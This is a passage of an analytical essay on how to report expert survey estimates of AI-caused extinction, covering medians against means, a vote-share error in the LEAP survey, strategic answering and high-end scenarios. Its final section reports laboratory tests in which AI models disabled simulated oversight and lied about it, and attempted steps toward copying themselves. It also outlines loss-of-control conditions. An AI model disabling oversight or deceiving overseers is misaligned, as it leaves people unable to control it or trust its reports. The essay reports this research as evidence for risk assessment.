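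It also matters whether a threshold includes the number itself, because people tend to answer in round numbers. The text of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes between 41% and 51% of researchers as giving a "greater than 10%" chance, but its chart labels the same group "10% or higher". The chart must be right, because the median answer to the question about losing control of AI was exactly 10%, which would be impossible if 51% had answered above 10%.

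A plot of every answer lets readers see clusters, gaps and outliers, and in the COP21 experiment a full display moved some policymakers' estimates closer to those of the climate models. But on a linear scale, answers of 0.01% and 0.5% look the same. A logarithmic scale separates them but cannot show zero.

Large surveys also have too many answers to show individually, so the 2023 paper showed a random 800 answers to one question. For forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends replacing the random subset with a shaded band that covers the middle half of the responses. This band would work poorly for estimates of extinction risk because it would leave out most of the high estimates, which come from a minority of respondents.

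Reporting each group's results separately keeps the mix of participants from determining the headline figure. In the 2022 tournament, the pooled median of about 1% for extinction from AI matched neither the AI experts' estimate (3%) nor the superforecasters' (0.38%). But readers can then pick the group they prefer. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the forecasting specialists more, if they had to trust either group, because subject experts forecast less well in earlier research. They wrote before the tournament's first accuracy results, in which the two groups did about equally well. A report that separates groups should therefore also give each group's size and forecasting record.

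Reporting a question's exact wording and time limit keeps readers from comparing the chance of extinction by 2030 with the chance of disempowerment at any time. The wording should also make clear what precautions the experts were to assume. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the estimated risk from an asteroid depends on whether people would try to deflect it. If experts give a low estimate because they expect governments to act, a government would be wrong to treat it as a reason not to act. The study behind Scribner's chart handled this better by estimating the risk if companies continued on their current path. Full wording takes up space, though, and many readers will skip it.

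Reporting the response rate helps readers avoid treating the participants as the whole profession, but readers may also dismiss a survey just because its rate is low. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%. It suggests that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people should expect a rate of about 10%, so the 15% in the AI Impacts survey is respectable. Comparing the people who answered with those who did not is more informative than the rate.

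### One result written three ways

The AI Impacts question with a limit of 100 years is a good test case because a decision-maker needs a time frame. A report could give only the median:

> AI researchers see a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster within 100 years.

It could give only the mean:

> AI researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster within 100 years at 14.4% on average.

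Or it could include most of what a reader needs to interpret the figures:

> In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% of those it contacted took part. A random group of 655 respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" within 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean 14.4%. About 41% answered 10% or more, and at least a quarter answered about 20% or more. A version of the question about losing control of AI, with no time limit, had a median answer of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. These are personal judgements, and nobody has a track record of forecasting such an event.

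Suppose an official is considering the precaution from the earlier example, which costs 3 units and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost 100. This time it would prevent only 30% of such disasters, so it is worth buying if the risk of disaster is above 10%.

| Version | Figure the official would probably use | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median only | 5% | −1.5 |
| Mean only | 14.4% | +1.3 |
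| Full report | Depends on how much the official trusts the higher group | Negative or positive |

The short versions lead to opposite decisions, and an official who reads only one would not learn that the other exists. The full report shows the official what the decision depends on, though it doesn't settle it. Given the median, the 59% of researchers who answered below 10% must have averaged less than 6%. The other 41% must have averaged at least 26%, and their answers account for at least three-quarters of the mean.

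If the official treats the groups as rival hypotheses, the precaution is worthwhile when the higher group has more than about a 28% chance of being right, and not worthwhile when that chance is below 20%. Between 20% and 28%, the answer depends on details missing from the published figures. An official who declines the precaution must therefore give the higher group much less weight than its 41% share of the sample, and should be able to explain why.

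The full version is about 110 words, short enough for an executive summary. A writer with room for only one sentence can still include the median, the mean and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more.

### How a share of votes became a probability

Even careful researchers can misreport what their participants estimated. The first report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts had instead predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" over "slow" or "moderate" as the best description of progress. A footnote in the report described a third quantity, the probability that the panellists would choose "rapid".

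A share of votes can be very different from a probability. A candidate whom everyone expects to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. In the same way, an expert could predict that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" while holding quite different beliefs about AI:

- One expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it by mistake if it does not. Her answer is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%.
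- Another thinks rapid progress has a 40% chance, but expects only half the panel to recognise it and 5% to choose "rapid" by mistake. His answer is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%.

This difference could change an official's decision. The panel's 2026 median estimates of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Combined with those medians, the first expert's beliefs would imply an overall risk of 2.8%, and the second's would imply 5.2%. If a precaution were worth buying only when the risk exceeded 3%, the official would buy it under the second estimate but not the first.

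The Forecasting Research Institute had a good reason for the unusual question. In 2030 people may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but anyone can count how many panellists say it has, so the institute can score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, a researcher there, also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, because each rested on several pieces of evidence. The institute corrected the text after titotal and another reader raised the problem. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

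The correction could not fix the data, because some participants probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a predicted share, and nobody can now tell which answers are which. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread it.

The choice of scenarios may also have influenced the answers. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. A reader of titotal's essay who expected much less progress argued that such an ambitious starting point could have raised the forecasts.

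To avoid the problem, titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, along with a separate question that the Forecasting Research Institute can score. In spring 2026, the institute collected forecasts of when rapid progress would arrive, which is closer to what most readers want to know. Whoever writes up a survey can also print the question next to the result, so that readers can notice any mismatch.

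### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think better reporting would not solve the main problem, because the estimates have no sound basis. They consider several ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and argue that all of them fail for extinction from AI.

The first method is to count similar past cases, as car insurers do. People have compared extinction from AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these reveals whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* adds that deaths from AI so far are too few to establish a trend. Even an established trend would describe today's technology rather than the future systems that worry people.

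A forecaster could also rely on a theory. Astronomers, for example, can estimate how often large asteroid impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have seen. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

A forecaster who greatly exaggerates tiny risks could still have an excellent track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, but the other never gives a figure below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better using a logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion using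 the Brier score.

They also suspect the estimates are too high, partly because of selection and partly because a high estimate has become a sign of commitment in parts of the AI safety community. Published medians may then anchor later forecasts, so estimates converge without new evidence.

Finally, they argue that a government can legitimately restrict the release of AI models only if it gives the people who would have benefited from them a justification they can examine. Citing an expert estimate of 5% is not enough. If officials treat extinction as an unlimited loss, even a tiny probability would justify almost any restriction.

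The argument about track records is weaker than some of the others because it depends partly on its example, in which the forecasters answer different questions and most of the events are far more likely than 1%. If both forecasters answered the same questions, and the true probabilities were spread evenly between zero and 1%, fewer than 2,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Researchers could collect that many questions about ordinary rare events, but skill at forecasting those might not carry over to extinction.

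Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters to report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to someone who answers 0% and is wrong. But they acknowledge in a footnote that an uncertain forecaster scores best on average by reporting the mean of the range. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible should report about 5%. That estimate is not inflated, because it is also the right figure for a decision based on those beliefs.

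Grace answers the broader objection by pointing out that every AI policy already relies on a guess about the future. She would rather use the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The survey also disproved a common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. But she does not consider the forecasts highly reliable, and thinks they are often a better reason to investigate the danger urgently than to act on the exact numbers. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others check who has been right about AI progress.

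A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also questioned how they can know that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, as they claim, if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that suit a range of possible estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked whether the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. An official needs to know the range of estimates, including its upper end, to follow either version of this advice.

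Rough estimates are still enough for some decisions. Suppose two other precautions would each prevent 30% of disasters that cost 100 units. One costs 0.1 units, so it is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.33%. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, which is for extinction alone, is high enough. The other costs 10 units and is worthwhile only if the risk is above 33%, which is higher than even the AI researchers' mean of 14.4%. The choice between median and mean matters only for precautions whose costs fall in between, such as the one that costs 3 units.

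Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that an official should not treat 5% or 14.4% as a measurement, especially when a costly restriction depends on it. Their argument does not justify leaving the estimates out of a report. They do not want forecasters to stop publishing, but they do want an explanation of the evidence behind each forecast. A good report should give the numbers along with the experts' main reasons for both the high and the low estimates.

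### Alarm, false balance and strategic answers

More detail about the minority of experts with high estimates could frighten readers or make a fringe view seem more widely held than it is. If a journalist gives one paragraph to experts who put the risk at 0.12% and another to those who put it at 20%, readers may assume that the two groups are the same size. Readers also interpret the same number very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would have used that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

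Reporters can best avoid false balance by stating how many experts hold each view. In the AI Impacts survey, too many researchers answered 10% or more to be treated as a fringe. But a story that gives one well-known researcher's estimate of 99.99% as much space as the views of hundreds of others exaggerates the support for that estimate.

Strategic answers are harder to prevent. Once researchers know that headlines will report the share who answer 10% or more, someone who believes 8% and wants regulation can answer 10%, and someone who believes 12% and opposes regulation can answer 9%. Suppose 33 of the 655 researchers believed 8% but answered 10%. The share answering 10% or more would rise by five percentage points, and the mean by only 0.1 points. If they answered 100% instead, the share would rise by the same amount, but the mean would rise by 4.6 points. The median would not change in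 either case, because 8% was already above it.

A little evidence suggests that people think about how others will use their answers. In 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers who declined its survey for their reasons. Only 12 replied, but two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including campaigns to slow AI progress.

A report that includes the median, the mean and several thresholds is harder to manipulate than one built around a single figure, because each summary has a different weakness. Organisers can also choose the thresholds before the survey and keep them private until it closes, though regular participants may guess them from earlier years. Asking experts what other experts will answer gives them less reason to exaggerate their own view, as one reader wrote in defence of the LEAP question, but such questions easily cause confusion, as LEAP's did.

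### High-end scenarios without a probability

A report can also describe a severe outcome without saying how likely it is, as the IPCC did when it warned of a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres. Planners can then ask what they would need if it happened. Bengio and colleagues already present four scenarios developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for AI progress by 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. These describe what AI might be able to do, and a high-end scenario would also describe how a catastrophe could follow.

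Bengio and colleagues argue that a loss of control would require AI with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The setting depends on the importance of the systems the AI works with, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An official could use this list to ask which AI systems can already change the settings of a power grid or open accounts with cloud computing providers, and who could disconnect those AI systems. The answers would be useful whether the risk was 0.4% or 14%.

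Such a scenario has no percentage for a headline to repeat or a respondent to exaggerate. But anyone can invent a disaster, so a scenario needs evidence for each step. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether readers would take seriously an unexplained prediction that aliens will land within ten years, and leaving out the probability would not make that prediction more credible. In laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Other models could not reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing identity checks to obtain computing power. A scenario that includes both results shows readers which steps researchers have observed and which remain speculative, and its writers can update it as new tests appear.

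Scenarios work best for cheap precautions, such as an agreed procedure for disconnecting a system. They are less useful for expensive ones, because an official deciding whether to spend the 3 units still needs some idea of whether the risk is above 10%. A vivid scenario may also frighten readers into ignoring probability, as the gruesome description of cancer did in Sunstein and Zeckhauser's experiment. A report that includes a scenario should therefore print the full survey result beside it.
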